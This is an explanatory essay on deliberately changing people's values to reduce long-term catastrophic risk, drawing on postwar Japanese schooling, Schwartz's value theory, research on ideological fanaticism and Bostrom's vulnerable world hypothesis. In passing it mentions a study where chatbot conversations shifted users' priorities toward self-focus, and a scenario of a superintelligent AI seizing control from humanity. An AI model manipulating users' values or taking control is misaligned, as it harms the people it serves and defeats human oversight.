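# Changing values on purpose to make the long-term future safer

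## What changing values on purpose means, and the argument for it

Deliberate value change means acting to change what other people value, whether by teaching, persuasion, law, institutions, treatment or drugs. Parents, churches, schools, advertisers and governments have long done this, mostly with the next few years or the next generation in mind. Some writers on humanity's long-term future now argue that policy should try to make certain value systems rarer, such as violent fanaticism or a wish to destroy civilization, because these could lead to human extinction or a permanently bad world if the people who hold them gained enough power. The argument draws on psychology, history and ethics, and a reader may well accept the claims from one of these fields and reject the rest.

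### A state rewrites its schoolbooks

Japan's schools after the Second World War are a well-documented case of changing values on purpose. Before 1945 they taught in the spirit of the Imperial Rescript on Education, an edict of 1890. Hiroshima for Peace's *Peace Education* describes the edict as demanding absolute devotion to the emperor system, along with filial piety and respect for the law. That teaching ended within months of Japan's defeat. The education ministry, now known as MEXT, records in its history of the period that in September 1945 it declared some textbook content unfit for classrooms, including anything that encouraged a fighting spirit. It then prohibited bayonet drill on October 3 and the martial arts on November 6.

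The Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers, who ran the occupation, went further and on October 22 ordered the Japanese government to examine, revise and control the content of all instruction (SCAP 1945). On December 31 SCAP (1945) suspended all courses in morals, Japanese history and geography, had the textbooks collected for pulping, and asked for substitute lessons in which pupils would discuss current events using press and radio material. In March 1947 the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed a Fundamental Law of Education. Its preamble, in the unofficial English version in MEXT's *改正後の教育基本法と改正前の教育基本法の英訳(試案)*, commits schools to bringing up people "who love truth and peace".

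A ten-year-old boy who lives through all this could change in several ways. If he stops drilling with a bayonet because the school no longer holds drill, his behavior has changed, though he may want the same things as before. If he learns that Japan has lost the war, which some textbooks still didn't reflect, a factual belief has changed. If he comes to oppose rearmament, he has changed an attitude, which is a judgment about one object or issue. If he no longer expects his classmates to bow at a school shrine, because the shrine is gone and nobody frowns at those who don't bow, a norm has changed. A norm is a rule of conduct that a group expects its members to follow.

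A value is a lasting, general aim or standard by which a person judges actions and outcomes. It is deeper and more stable than an attitude to one issue, so attitudes can change while values stay the same. A man who prizes peace may favor a particular war because he believes that an attack is coming, and better information would then turn him against it. His values change only if he begins to judge by a different general standard, so that he gives peace more weight and glory less in a playground quarrel, in a vote at thirty and in a job offer from an arms maker.

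A terminal value is one that a person holds for its own sake and not as a means to something else. After the new lessons, one pupil might oppose war because the last war burned down his city. He values peace as a means to safety, so he could support war again if he thought it would bring safety. Another pupil might value peace for its own sake. The two could give the same answers to most questions for years.

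A value system is a set of values that a person, group or society holds and ranks against one another. *Values* (2015), an overview of the psychology, notes that researchers can study values in both individuals and groups, but seldom study attitudes at both levels. A group's values can differ from those of its members. *Why social values cannot be changed for the sake of conservation*, by Manfredo, Bruskotter and colleagues, cites research on US Forest Service employees who felt that the agency ranked timber above recreation and wildlife. Many of them followed that ranking at work although their own was the reverse. A Japanese teacher could likewise have taught devotion to the emperor without much feeling it, and could later have taught peace the same way.

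### How psychologists describe and measure values

The best-known modern theory is that of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, gives values six features. They are beliefs bound up with feeling; they refer to desirable goals; they hold across situations; they serve as standards for judging actions, people and events; each person ranks them by importance; and it is the ranking that guides action, since most choices serve one value at the expense of another. (Schwartz thus counts values as a kind of belief, about what is desirable. The contrast with the pupil's beliefs above is a contrast with beliefs about facts.)

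Schwartz derives ten basic values from three things every human group has to manage: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social life, and the survival and welfare of the group. The ten are power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. He arranges them in a circle, where neighboring values are compatible and opposite values conflict. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) names the two axes of conflict openness to change versus conservation, and self-enhancement versus self-transcendence. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, use a refined version of the theory that splits the ten values into nineteen on the same circle.

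In these terms, the Japanese reformers wanted pupils to rank universalism, which includes "a world at peace", higher and to rank power and obedience lower. The scheme describes the most worrying cases less well. All ten values are things their holders regard as good, and none is hatred of an enemy or a wish to see civilization end. A dangerous value system would have to be either an extreme ranking of ordinary values or something the questionnaires do not measure.

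Researchers measure values with two main questionnaires. The Schwartz Value Survey asks people to rate 56 items, such as social justice, as guiding principles in their lives. The Portrait Values Questionnaire is easier to answer. It describes a person in a sentence or two and asks "How much like you is this person?", with six answers from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". For example, someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things represents power. Because some people call everything important, researchers adjust each answer for the respondent's average, so the scores show how important each value is to that person relative to the others.

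Schwartz argues that self-reported values are more than lip service, because the scores correlate with conduct, including voting and choice of occupation, and because people eager to look good did not rate values as more important in studies from Finland and Israel. Questions about current issues are a poorer guide to people's values. He cites work by Clarke and colleagues on a rival scale, in which replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many respondents counted as materialists. A survey that asked Japanese adults about rearmament would have the same weakness, because their answers would change with the news.

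A person's overall ranking of values usually changes over years, but the priorities active in a given moment change easily. Rahman and colleagues had 200 US adults give advice on other people's dilemmas. Those who first discussed a dilemma with a chatbot reported priorities 0.31 to 0.43 scale points more self-focused than a control group did, but the gap had almost disappeared by the next task. A questionnaire given right after a lesson might record a similarly temporary shift.

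### Changing what people want, and limiting what they can do

Schooling is the most familiar means of deliberate value change, and Manfredo and colleagues list government policy and organized deliberation alongside it as means that others have proposed. The Japanese reformers used several means at once, rewriting lessons, supplying media material and changing the law. They deliberately chose a law over a new imperial edict. According to MEXT's *The Treatment of the Imperial Rescript on Education*, many educators advised the government to issue such an edict, but three successive ministers avoided doing so because they feared it would be tainted by the old one. Another means is persuading adults through argument and campaigning. Rehabilitation works on people who have already committed violence or joined a violent movement. Biomedical treatment would act on the brain directly, for example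 with a drug meant to reduce aggression or increase empathy.

All of these aim at what people want. Other measures limit what people can do, whatever they want. One test is whether the measure would still work if its target's desires stayed the same. A locked armory would, because it stops even a man who wants to shoot, but a lesson on peace works only if it changes what he wants. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay that recommends both kinds of measure, proposes promoting principles such as classical liberalism, which would reduce the number of fanatics. It also proposes controlling access to the computing power behind advanced AI, which would keep a dangerous tool from the fanatics who remain. In practice the two kinds mix. When the occupation removed militarist teachers, it limited what those teachers could do in order to shape what their pupils would want.

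### The argument in five premises

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent loss of most of what the future could have been worth. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research group Forethought, describes such a loss without extinction, in which a superintelligent AI takes control from humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves the human species as people now conserve giant pandas. What counts as such a loss depends on a view of what is valuable, and *Democratising Risk* objects that abstract definitions in this field often contain hidden moral assumptions.

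Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values controls the future and nobody can revise it any longer. Japan never came near it, since the Rescript governed schools for over half a century but ended after a lost war, and the law of 1947 was in turn replaced by a new version in 2006. The fear is of a regime with no rival left to defeat it and no later generation able to change course. Even mediocre values, held forever, could waste most of the future's potential value.

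The argument for changing values to make the long-term future safer then runs as follows.

1. Some value systems endanger the long-term future. Their holders, given enough power, would make a very bad long-term outcome much more likely.
2. Making these value systems rarer or milder would remove a worthwhile share of the danger.
3. People can move values on purpose, in a chosen direction, and the values stay moved.
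4. People can say which outcomes are good and bad well enough to choose the direction.
5. The attempt does not cause more harm or wrong than it prevents.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives a reason for the first premise that does not rest on history alone. It is about a mindset that combines absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and willingness to use any means. Most deaths today come from disease, accidents and other things that nobody intends. The essay argues that as technology gives people more control over the world, outcomes will depend less on such accidents and more on powerful agents' terminal values, meaning what they value for its own sake. In an online discussion of fanaticism, David Althaus adds that people may quarrel less about jobs and prices in a world of great abundance, and that more of their conflicts would then be about terminal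 values.

The argument needs all five premises. Someone who thinks each is 80% likely to be true, and treats them as independent, should think there is about a 33% chance that all five are true (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The premises are probably not independent, and some of the links between them create problems for the argument. The stronger the tools that make premise 3 true, the more damage a mistaken or corrupt user could do with them, which makes premise 5 harder to defend. Premise 4 also depends on premise 1, because calling a value system dangerous to the future requires some idea of which futures are bad.

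### How each premise could fail in the Japanese case

According to MEXT, the occupation authorities believed that Shinto ideas had lent legitimacy to ultranationalism and so helped lead the Japanese people into war. They may have been wrong about the cause. If competition for territory and raw materials or the army's hold on the government drove the war, then the schoolbooks did little more than supply the language used to talk about it. Premise 1 could also fail in a milder way. A value system can be terrible for a country's neighbors without threatening the long-term future. The war in the Pacific killed millions of people, but it didn't end civilization or permanently set its course.

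If the schools did breed the danger, the question for premise 2 is how much of it new lessons would remove. A pupil who was ten in 1947 turned fifty in 1987, so for decades most of the people deciding on war and peace would have finished school before the reform. The new Japanese lessons also did not reach pupils in other countries. And if a few determined leaders can start a war, making the average citizen gentler may not prevent one.

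Premise 3 includes several claims, the first of which is that the lessons would change anyone. By October 1947 officials had examined about 650,000 people in education. MEXT reports that the screening committee disqualified 2,623 and another 2,717 lost their posts automatically. Together that is less than 1%, though many others resigned to avoid the process. So most of the people who had taught the Rescript now taught its replacement, and their pupils may have only learned to recite new phrases for the examination. Or the lessons might have changed values in a way nobody chose, by making pupils distrust anything a school teaches about right and wrong.

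The change in values also has to last. MEXT's *Revisions of the Courses of Study and the Development of Teaching Method* recounts that once the occupation ended, there was general agreement that the curriculum needed a thorough review, and the social studies course that had absorbed the old morals subject was controversial. New courses of study followed in 1958. The 2006 education law replaced a reference to people who love truth and peace with one to people who "long for truth and justice". It also added love of country to the aims of education, while keeping world peace among them. The new wording doesn't show what pupils value, but it does show how a later government can use the same means to promote slightly different values.

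People who agreed on a great deal disagreed almost at once about direction, which is the subject of premise 4. The education ministry announced its aim of abolishing militaristic attitudes on September 15, 1945, before the occupation published any plans, as MEXT's *Educational Policy for the Construction of a New Japan* points out. *Re-educating the Japanese*, a study of the first postwar education minister, Maeda Tamon, describes his plan to end regimental teaching and encourage critical thinking and science, while keeping the emperor as the source of moral education. Maeda wrongly assumed that this would satisfy the occupiers. Both sides wanted militarism out of the classroom, but they disagreed about what children should be taught to revere in its place. Someone could also question their shared aim, because a people raised never to fight may invite conquest by others who are willing to.

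On premise 5, MEXT's *The Character of Postwar Education* credits the reforms with breaking down old barriers, but also says that the occupiers rushed through some measures that ignored Japan's cultural circumstances and caused considerable confusion among the people who had to carry them out. Besides causing such harms, changing values this way may be wrong even if everything goes smoothly. SCAP's December order held teachers personally accountable for obeying its spirit as well as its letter, and also told the ministry to prescribe discussion methods that would encourage independent thinking. Pupils and their parents had not chosen the values being taught. The previous regime had also removed teachers for their opinions, which is why the occupation's first directive gave preference in reappointment to those who had lost their jobs for liberal or anti-militarist views. If a ministry has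 the power to decide what children should value, its next leaders will have that power too.

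## Value systems said to endanger the future

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and his co-authors, makes the most detailed case for premise 1, that some value systems endanger the long-term future. It combines a count of historical atrocities, a six-country survey and arguments about war and punishment. Althaus and his co-authors worry less about any one creed than about people holding a creed fanatically, a pattern they find in Nazism, totalitarian communism and religious fundamentalism.

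### Three marks of ideological fanaticism

Under this definition, an ideological fanatic has all three of the following traits. The first is absolute certainty. He believes that a book, a leader or a party cannot be wrong, and he treats doubt as wicked. The second is that he divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them". The "them" can include people with similar beliefs. Stalin executed Trotskyists, who were fellow communists, and the Islamic State (ISIS) murdered Muslims whom it judged insufficiently pious. The third is a readiness to use any means, including mass killing, where empathy or respect for law would hold most people back.

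Althaus and his co-authors think the worst danger requires certainty, hatred and a willingness to use violence. A Nazi who thought his racial theories were only probably true might still change his mind. Someone who is certain but hates nobody has no motive for mass harm, and someone who hates but refuses violence does little with his hatred. Strong conviction alone isn't enough. Martin Luther King Jr. held radical views for his time, but he listened to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence. All three traits also come in degrees, and many members of fanatical movements are conformists or careerists.

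Only part of fanaticism is strictly a matter of values. Certainty is a way of holding beliefs, and much of what fanatics say about their enemies is factually false. Better information could in principle correct these claims without changing anyone's values, but a person who regards doubt as treason won't take it in.

### Why study values as well as regimes

Earlier writers on political catastrophe mostly studied forms of government, above all totalitarianism, which adds complete ideological control and mass mobilization to ordinary authoritarian rule. Althaus and his co-authors give two reasons for studying terminal values as well.

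They argue that fanatics create totalitarian states more often than the reverse. Hitler set out his views in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, almost a decade before he took power, and Lenin called for a bloody war of extermination in 1906. Someone who believes that a large part of humanity is irredeemably evil needs a system that denies those people votes and fair trials. The dates show that the convictions came before the regimes, but not how often such convictions lead to such regimes, because the historical record contains little about the pamphleteers who wrote the same things and never governed.

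Their other reason is that AI might let one person do enormous harm without a state. In the past, a small group could do that only by capturing one. If someone controlled a superintelligent AI that did whatever he intended, and so didn't need a state, his own values would matter more than his country's constitution. This argument depends on a forecast about AI that historical evidence can't confirm.

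### The death toll since 1800

For that historical evidence, they listed 116 events of intentional mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, for a total of 266 million deaths. The ten worst account for 181 million, or 68%. They judged that ideological fanaticism was a major driver of eight of those ten, including the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, in which a self-proclaimed messiah waged holy war against "demons", and the mass killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Of the other two, they attributed King Leopold II's rule in the Congo mainly to greed and the First World War mainly to competition between great powers.

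They then sorted the events with more than 500,000 deaths, which make up 253 million of the total, by regime and by motive. Fanatical actors account for 174 million of these deaths (69%) and non-fanatical actors for 40 million (16%), with about 39 million in neither group. Totalitarian regimes account for 60% and democracies for less than 3%. Since 138 million of the 174 million deaths attributed to fanatical actors happened under totalitarian regimes, it is hard to separate the effect of a fanatical mindset from the effect of unchecked power with these figures.

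The fanatical share also depends on which events are counted. The count includes only intentional deaths, because these reveal what people want, so it leaves out the famines in British India (25 to 30 million deaths) and the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward (around 30 million). Althaus has argued that selecting deliberate killings didn't guarantee the finding that most of the worst cases involved fanaticism, because people also kill deliberately for land, money or personal power. Adding these famines wouldn't overturn the finding. The fanatical share would fall from 69% to about 66% if the Great Leap Forward counts as fanatical, or to about 56% if it counts as a blunder.

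The starting date favors the thesis more. The Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed over 15 million people, mostly before 1800, and profit largely drove both. The Mongol conquests also fall outside the window. Measuring deaths as a share of world population would probably add the Napoleonic Wars and reduce the eight fanatical cases to seven. The rule about intention is also applied unevenly, since the totals for the Taiping Rebellion, the Dungan Revolt (another nineteenth-century war in China) and the Congo include deaths from disease and hunger.

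Another objection is that Althaus and his co-authors classified the events themselves. They say that they are not historians and remain unsure of many classifications, and they have published their data and reasoning. The Cato Institute's researcher took more care when counting 3,577 victims of ideologically motivated killers. He gave three colleagues his definitions and the list of killers and had them assign motives independently. They agreed with him 95.7% of the time. Deciding whether a killer was an Islamist is easier than deciding whether fanaticism was a major cause of a war, but the same exercise would at least show how far the 69% depends on who does the judging. Bringing the share below half would require reclassifying events with about 48 million deaths. Small errors wouldn't change the total that much, though a different view of the Second World War might.

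### Whether the ideology did the killing

Even if every classification is right, fanatics may have been present at an atrocity that had other causes. In Germany the Nazis and the Communists together won 13% of the vote in 1928 and 56% by 1933. Hitler had published his program well before 1928, but the economy collapsed between those two years. A reader who thinks that material conditions drive history will conclude that the slump caused the change. Similarly, by a crude count in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, more than 70% of the major revolutions between 1900 and 2010 happened during great-power conflicts or as a direct result of them.

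The reply is that hardship explains why people wanted drastic change but not which change they got. The United States and Britain also went through the Depression, but neither built extermination camps. Althaus and his co-authors claim only that fanaticism was one of the few most important causes in the eight cases, and plausibly the most important in some, such as the Holocaust and the Cultural Revolution.

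They also point to North and South Korea, which have diverged greatly in freedom and wealth since the country split. Critics answer that this shows the power of institutions. Kim Il Sung's ideology helped to shape the North's institutions, but rival foreign powers had also divided the country and backed opposite sides, so the comparison is weaker than it looks.

Better evidence that fanatical beliefs themselves influence behavior comes from cases where fanatics damaged their own interests. Nazi Germany drove out Jewish scientists, some of whom then helped its enemies defeat it. ISIS spent scarce resources holding Dabiq, a town of little strategic value, because a prophecy placed a final battle there. A group motivated only by greed or competition for territory would have done the opposite in both cases.

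A different objection is that people who think of themselves as reasonable have also permitted mass killing. In Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, the army and allied militias killed between 500,000 and 1 million people in an anti-communist purge, with encouragement and intelligence support from Western powers that presented themselves as defenders of freedom. In British India, laissez-faire doctrine and colonial rule made droughts deadlier. Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, German philosophers who wrote in response to fascism, thought the danger lay in modern reason itself, which they feared could be reduced to calculation and control, without any concern for whether the goal was good.

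Althaus has answered that Nazism rejected reason and evidence from the start and was merely efficient at administration. He regards the anti-communism behind the Indonesian killings as fanatical too, because its adherents saw a struggle between good and evil in which anything was allowed. He thinks the American officials who supported the purge violated their own country's principles, and that a free press, courts and elections later made it possible to expose and condemn what they had done.

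The point about self-correction is a good one, although the correction came too late for the people killed in Indonesia. The other half of the answer is less convincing. Communists can likewise say that Stalin betrayed communism, and if every atrocity by a liberal state counts as a lapse into fanaticism, no atrocity could count against liberalism. The tally by regime doesn't settle the matter either, since assigning each death to the government whose forces did the killing would leave out any foreign sponsor. Part of the objection still holds. A society can fall into the fanatical pattern while its official creed is tolerant, so the name of a creed is a poor guide to the danger.

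### How fanatical values could lead to war

All of these atrocities ended, and the human population recovered. Supporting Premise 1 therefore requires explaining how similar values could one day cause extinction or a permanent loss. The most familiar route is war, which raises the chance that someone uses nuclear or biological weapons and makes it harder for states to cooperate on anything else.

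War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a bargain that both would prefer. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them, state A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and a war would do each side damage worth 10. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

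If A's leaders are sure that God or history is on their side and put their chance of winning at 90%, they will demand at least 80. B still offers at most 70, so they can't reach a deal. A deal also fails if A treats the territory as a sacred value, one it refuses to trade against anything else. Any partial share is then worthless to A, so it prefers to fight for the whole, which B won't hand over. Althaus and his co-authors give the example of the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where the holiest site in Judaism lies beneath the third holiest in Islam. A leader who does compromise may be killed for it. In 1995, Yigal Amir shot the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin for being willing to give up land that Amir believed God had promised.

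Imperial Japan fits the same pattern. Its government arguably saw surrender as an unthinkable disgrace, and it fought on even after the loss of its navy and supply lines, the firebombing of its cities and the destruction of Hiroshima.

Fanatics' threats are also easier to believe than their promises. If a man thinks you are evil and deserve to die, you will believe him when he threatens to kill you, but you have little reason to trust his offer of friendship. His opponents then gain nothing from concessions and may decide to fight while they still can. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to extract more concessions, and war followed. Two years later Hitler broke his own pact with Stalin. Ordinary rivals also have trouble trusting each other, though hatred plausibly makes the problem worse.

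### Punishment without limit, and what a survey found

Most people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer to some extent, but they would punish relatively few people, and not forever. Fanatics may drop both limits because they see a large part of humanity as evil and no punishment as too long. Until now, the cost of running prisons and the deaths of prisoners have limited how many people fanatics could punish and for how long. Althaus and his co-authors fear that advanced AI could remove these practical limits by making it cheap to inflict extreme suffering on a vast scale and without end.

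To find out whether anyone wants such a thing, they surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They kept the 1,084 respondents (about 35%) who passed two attention checks, reported answering honestly, gave a plausible age and did not grossly contradict themselves on two questions. The first asked what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life, and a later one asked what share deserves unbearable pain forever. They excluded anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110%.

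The main measure was deliberately strict. It counted only respondents who agreed with a statement in favor of eternal punishment, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said at least 1% of humanity deserves this.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If hell did not exist, we should create it | 11–14% | 19–25% |
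| The world should have a system of endless unbearable pain for the deserving | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

These numbers are startling, and the researchers advise caution in interpreting them. People answer abstract hypothetical questions unreliably, and many may have treated this one as a chance to say how much they dislike evil people. The samples aren't representative of their countries' populations, and they came from online panels whose members earn more by answering quickly. Professionals translated the questions, but the meaning may still have shifted.

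The data from Pakistan were the worst, as only 13% of respondents there met the criteria. Of these, 51% agreed that we should create hell, 25% agreed and also chose "forever", and 10.5% gave both of those answers and also said that at least 1% of people deserve it. Comparisons between countries are even less reliable, because one company recruited the main British and American samples and another recruited the samples from the other four countries.

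Agreement about hell correlated with sadism (0.25) and with several questions about fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). These correlations leave most of the differences between people unexplained, so the wish for endless punishment is not confined to fanatics or sadists. The survey suggests that a noticeable minority will endorse eternal torment on a questionnaire, but whether they would ever act on it is unknown. Althaus and his co-authors add that, with a powerful enough AI, carrying out a wish might take no more effort than ticking a box.

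### Refusal to revise

The last route leads directly to value lock-in. A ruler has a reason to leave room for correction only if he suspects that he may be wrong. One who is certain will see any process of open reflection as a threat, including the proposed "long reflection", in which humanity would settle what is valuable before taking irreversible steps.

History gives some support to the fear that such rulers are hard to remove from within. Stalin and Mao held power until they died, and only then did the way open to change. Foreign armies brought down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes how AI might keep a dictator in power even longer, through total surveillance and through technologies that let him live indefinitely. These are conjectures. But certainty is the most worrying of the three marks for the very long run, because lock-in requires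 only a ruler who is sure of himself and has the means to stay, even without hatred or war.

### Cruel people, and people who want humanity to end

Fanaticism is easy to confuse with malevolence, which in this literature means a personality high in narcissism, manipulativeness, psychopathy or sadism. The serial killer Ted Bundy, for example, was malevolent but had no significant ideology. Many fanatics are sincere, and some will die for their cause, whereas malevolent people mostly act in their own interest, which makes them easier to buy off. Malevolent people are also more likely to wish they were different, while fanatics tend to endorse their hatred on reflection.

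Fanaticism combined with dark traits may be worse than either alone. Althaus and his co-authors observe that the leaders of fanatical movements almost always score high on the dark traits, while their followers are often ordinary people in search of meaning. A cruel man acting alone can kill a few people, but with a creed that turns his cruelty into a duty, he can recruit millions who aren't cruel. This complicates premise 1, because the danger in such a movement comes partly from the leader's personality, which isn't a value system and is unlikely to be changed by schoolbooks.

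Most fanatics want to rule the world, so they need other people to survive. A much smaller number of people want civilization or humanity to end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for those who would destroy civilization even if it greatly harmed them. The clearest example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to start a global pandemic to "redeem" humanity. Its members saw mass death as a kind of rescue, so their motive was moral in form.

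Some philosophers hold that only reducing suffering matters, and a radical version of that view could also imply that all life should be ended. Althaus and his co-authors estimate that the radical version almost certainly has fewer than 1,000 adherents worldwide, and note that prominent thinkers of this school stress cooperation and compromise. Small numbers are less reassuring here than with fanatics, who have usually needed a mass following to capture a state, because a group that only wants to destroy needs just a weapon and a few capable people.

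### Danger by neglect

Indifference can endanger the future even when nobody wishes harm. A voter who gives no weight to people born after his death has no reason to pay for protection against a disaster that might happen in a century, and elected politicians have an incentive to agree with him. The famines in British India showed how a government can let millions die without intending to kill them.

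Althaus's answer again relies on technological progress. Someone who merely tolerates suffering will let others remove it once that takes little effort, but a fanatic who wants the suffering will refuse. This argument is persuasive for a distant and very advanced civilization, but less helpful for judging whether humanity will become one. A society that neglects its descendants could fail to prepare for an engineered plague long before it could abolish disease.

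The essay also calls factory farming, which kills hundreds of billions of animals a year, arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time, but leaves it out of the atrocity table for methodological and practical reasons. People who eat cheap meat are not fanatics, and most of them give the animals' interests little or no weight. If the essay is right about factory farming, the greatest harm in the world today comes from a narrow moral circle (the set of beings whose interests people count) and has little to do with fanaticism.

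Neglect can help fanatics as well. Other countries may leave a monstrous regime alone because intervention is expensive and the victims are far away. The United States entered the Second World War only in late 1941, after Japan had attacked it.

### Whether longtermism belongs on the list

Caring about the distant future does not guarantee safety, since Hitler planned for a thousand years. Émile Torres, a former visiting scholar at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, has this worry about people who want to protect the long-term future. In the Current Affairs article *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, Torres calls longtermism "an immensely dangerous ideology" and describes it as the view that what matters most is fulfilling humanity's potential over millions of years or more.

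The charge is based on arithmetic that longtermists have published. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill consider a future with 10¹⁴ lives still to come and a reduction in extinction risk of one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. Multiplying the two gives 10⁶, so they value this reduction as highly as saving a million people. Larger estimates of the future population give far higher values. Torres concludes that someone who reasons like this could dismiss or inflict almost any present suffering for a slightly better chance at an enormous future.

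Torres thus describes two dangers, neglect and licence. The charge of neglect has some support. Bostrom has called the worst disasters of the past "mere ripples" in the big picture, and the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 for climate change and 1 in 10 for superintelligent machines. A person who ranks causes by such figures will put climate change fairly low, however many people it kills. Longtermists can answer that giving a problem lower priority isn't indifference, and that others already work on climate change. But if the ranking is mistaken, the people it put last are the ones harmed.

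There is less evidence that longtermism licenses killing. Greaves and MacAskill compare two ways of helping people, so their argument doesn't imply that anyone may kill a million people to get the same benefit. A longtermist can accept their calculation and still support a firm ban on murder. Longtermism also doesn't fit the three marks of fanaticism well. Its arguments rely on probabilities rather than certainty, and they don't cast any group of humans as the enemy. Current Affairs does report intolerance of critics, including three colleagues who withdrew from joint work with Torres under pressure, but it reports no killing in longtermism's name.

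A remaining worry is that someone inclined to certainty could in the future take up the idea, drop the probabilities and conclude that a nearly infinite end justifies any means. Althaus and his co-authors partly concede this. They admire effective altruism, the movement in which longtermism developed, but say that it might itself become fanatical. This is one reason they prefer to promote classical liberalism, which has more concrete rules about courts and divided powers.

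### Who decides what goes on the list

The three marks are meant to be neutral between creeds, because they concern how people hold a view and what they will do for it. In practice, the results of applying them depend a good deal on the questions asked. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6 to 12% of humanity, are ideological fanatics. It uses support for ideological violence as its main sign of fanaticism and relies largely on surveys that are 10 to 20 years old. The estimate includes around 350 million Muslims who told pollsters that they support the death penalty for leaving Islam. Some of them may show all three marks, while others may be repeating what they were taught is the law and would never harm anyone.

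As a check, the essay cites Gallup data in which about 760 million adults said it is sometimes justified for individuals or small groups to target and kill civilians. That figure leaves out people who approve of such killings only when a state carries them out, as in Indonesia in 1965.

The treatment of sacred values isn't neutral either. Althaus and his co-authors regard an absolute commitment to human rights as much less dangerous than an absolute commitment to a long religious code, because human rights are compatible with many ways of life, while a strict code rules out most of them. This reasoning is sensible, and most liberals would accept it, but it depends on the content of a creed as well as how people hold it. A believer who thinks that most ways of life lead to damnation won't find it impartial.

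People with very different ideas of a good future can agree most easily on the danger of extreme movements, such as those that call for exterminating a whole class of people or try to start a pandemic, because almost any future they hope for requires that they and their children stay alive. Whether to also list strict religion, technocratic liberalism, indifference to animals or longtermism as dangerous depends more on the values of whoever is writing the list.

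## How much danger a change in motives would remove

Suppose people agreed on which value systems are dangerous. Premise 2 says that making these value systems rarer or milder would remove a worthwhile share of the danger. Whether that is true depends largely on how many dangerous people a catastrophe requires. A civil war needs thousands of willing fighters, so halving their number might prevent it. But if one person with an engineered virus could kill most of humanity, halving the number of people who want to do so would still leave enough people to cause the catastrophe.

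### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls (beneficial inventions) and gray ones (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. As an example, he imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear explosion from common household materials. A nuclear bomb actually requires material that is very hard to produce, and he thinks humanity was lucky in this.

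His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", which is roughly how the world is now. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a terrible crime, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People and governments also have a wide range of motives. Most want things like money, status and comfort, but a few belong to the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

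Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% lasting over a decade. Humanity could recover from that, so his estimates apply only roughly to existential catastrophe.

Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) describes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and treats the two as ends of a continuum. The nearer the world is to the friendly end, the less harm the apocalyptic residual can do and the less there is to gain from shrinking it. Even in a friendly world, a fanatical government could start a war or lock in its values.

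Bostrom describes several ways a technology could devastate civilization. It could make mass destruction easy for individuals, give powerful states a reason to attack, tempt billions of people into small harmful acts, or cause an accident that nobody foresaw. In 1954 an American nuclear test released more than twice the energy its designers had calculated, and a worse error of the same kind could in principle end civilization even if everyone involved meant well. Kinder motives would hardly help prevent such accidents, and Bostrom leaves them out when he asks what "preference modification", his term for changing what people want, could achieve.

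### When a few individuals are enough

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and that no threat of punishment would deter them. In a world of 8 billion people, that is more than 8,000. The motives he lists for mass destruction include ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and the wish to see what would happen. Several of these are not value systems. If hateful ideologies account for half of the residual, eliminating every such ideology would still leave the other half.

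Some technologies might need only one willing user, so shrinking the residual would not help unless it shrank to zero, which Bostrom thinks may be completely infeasible. Others might need several hundred people, each attacking a different city. Since nobody knows which kind will be developed, he spreads his uncertainty about the number of people needed evenly over several orders of magnitude, and suggests that halving the residual would reduce this type of risk by about 5% or 10%.

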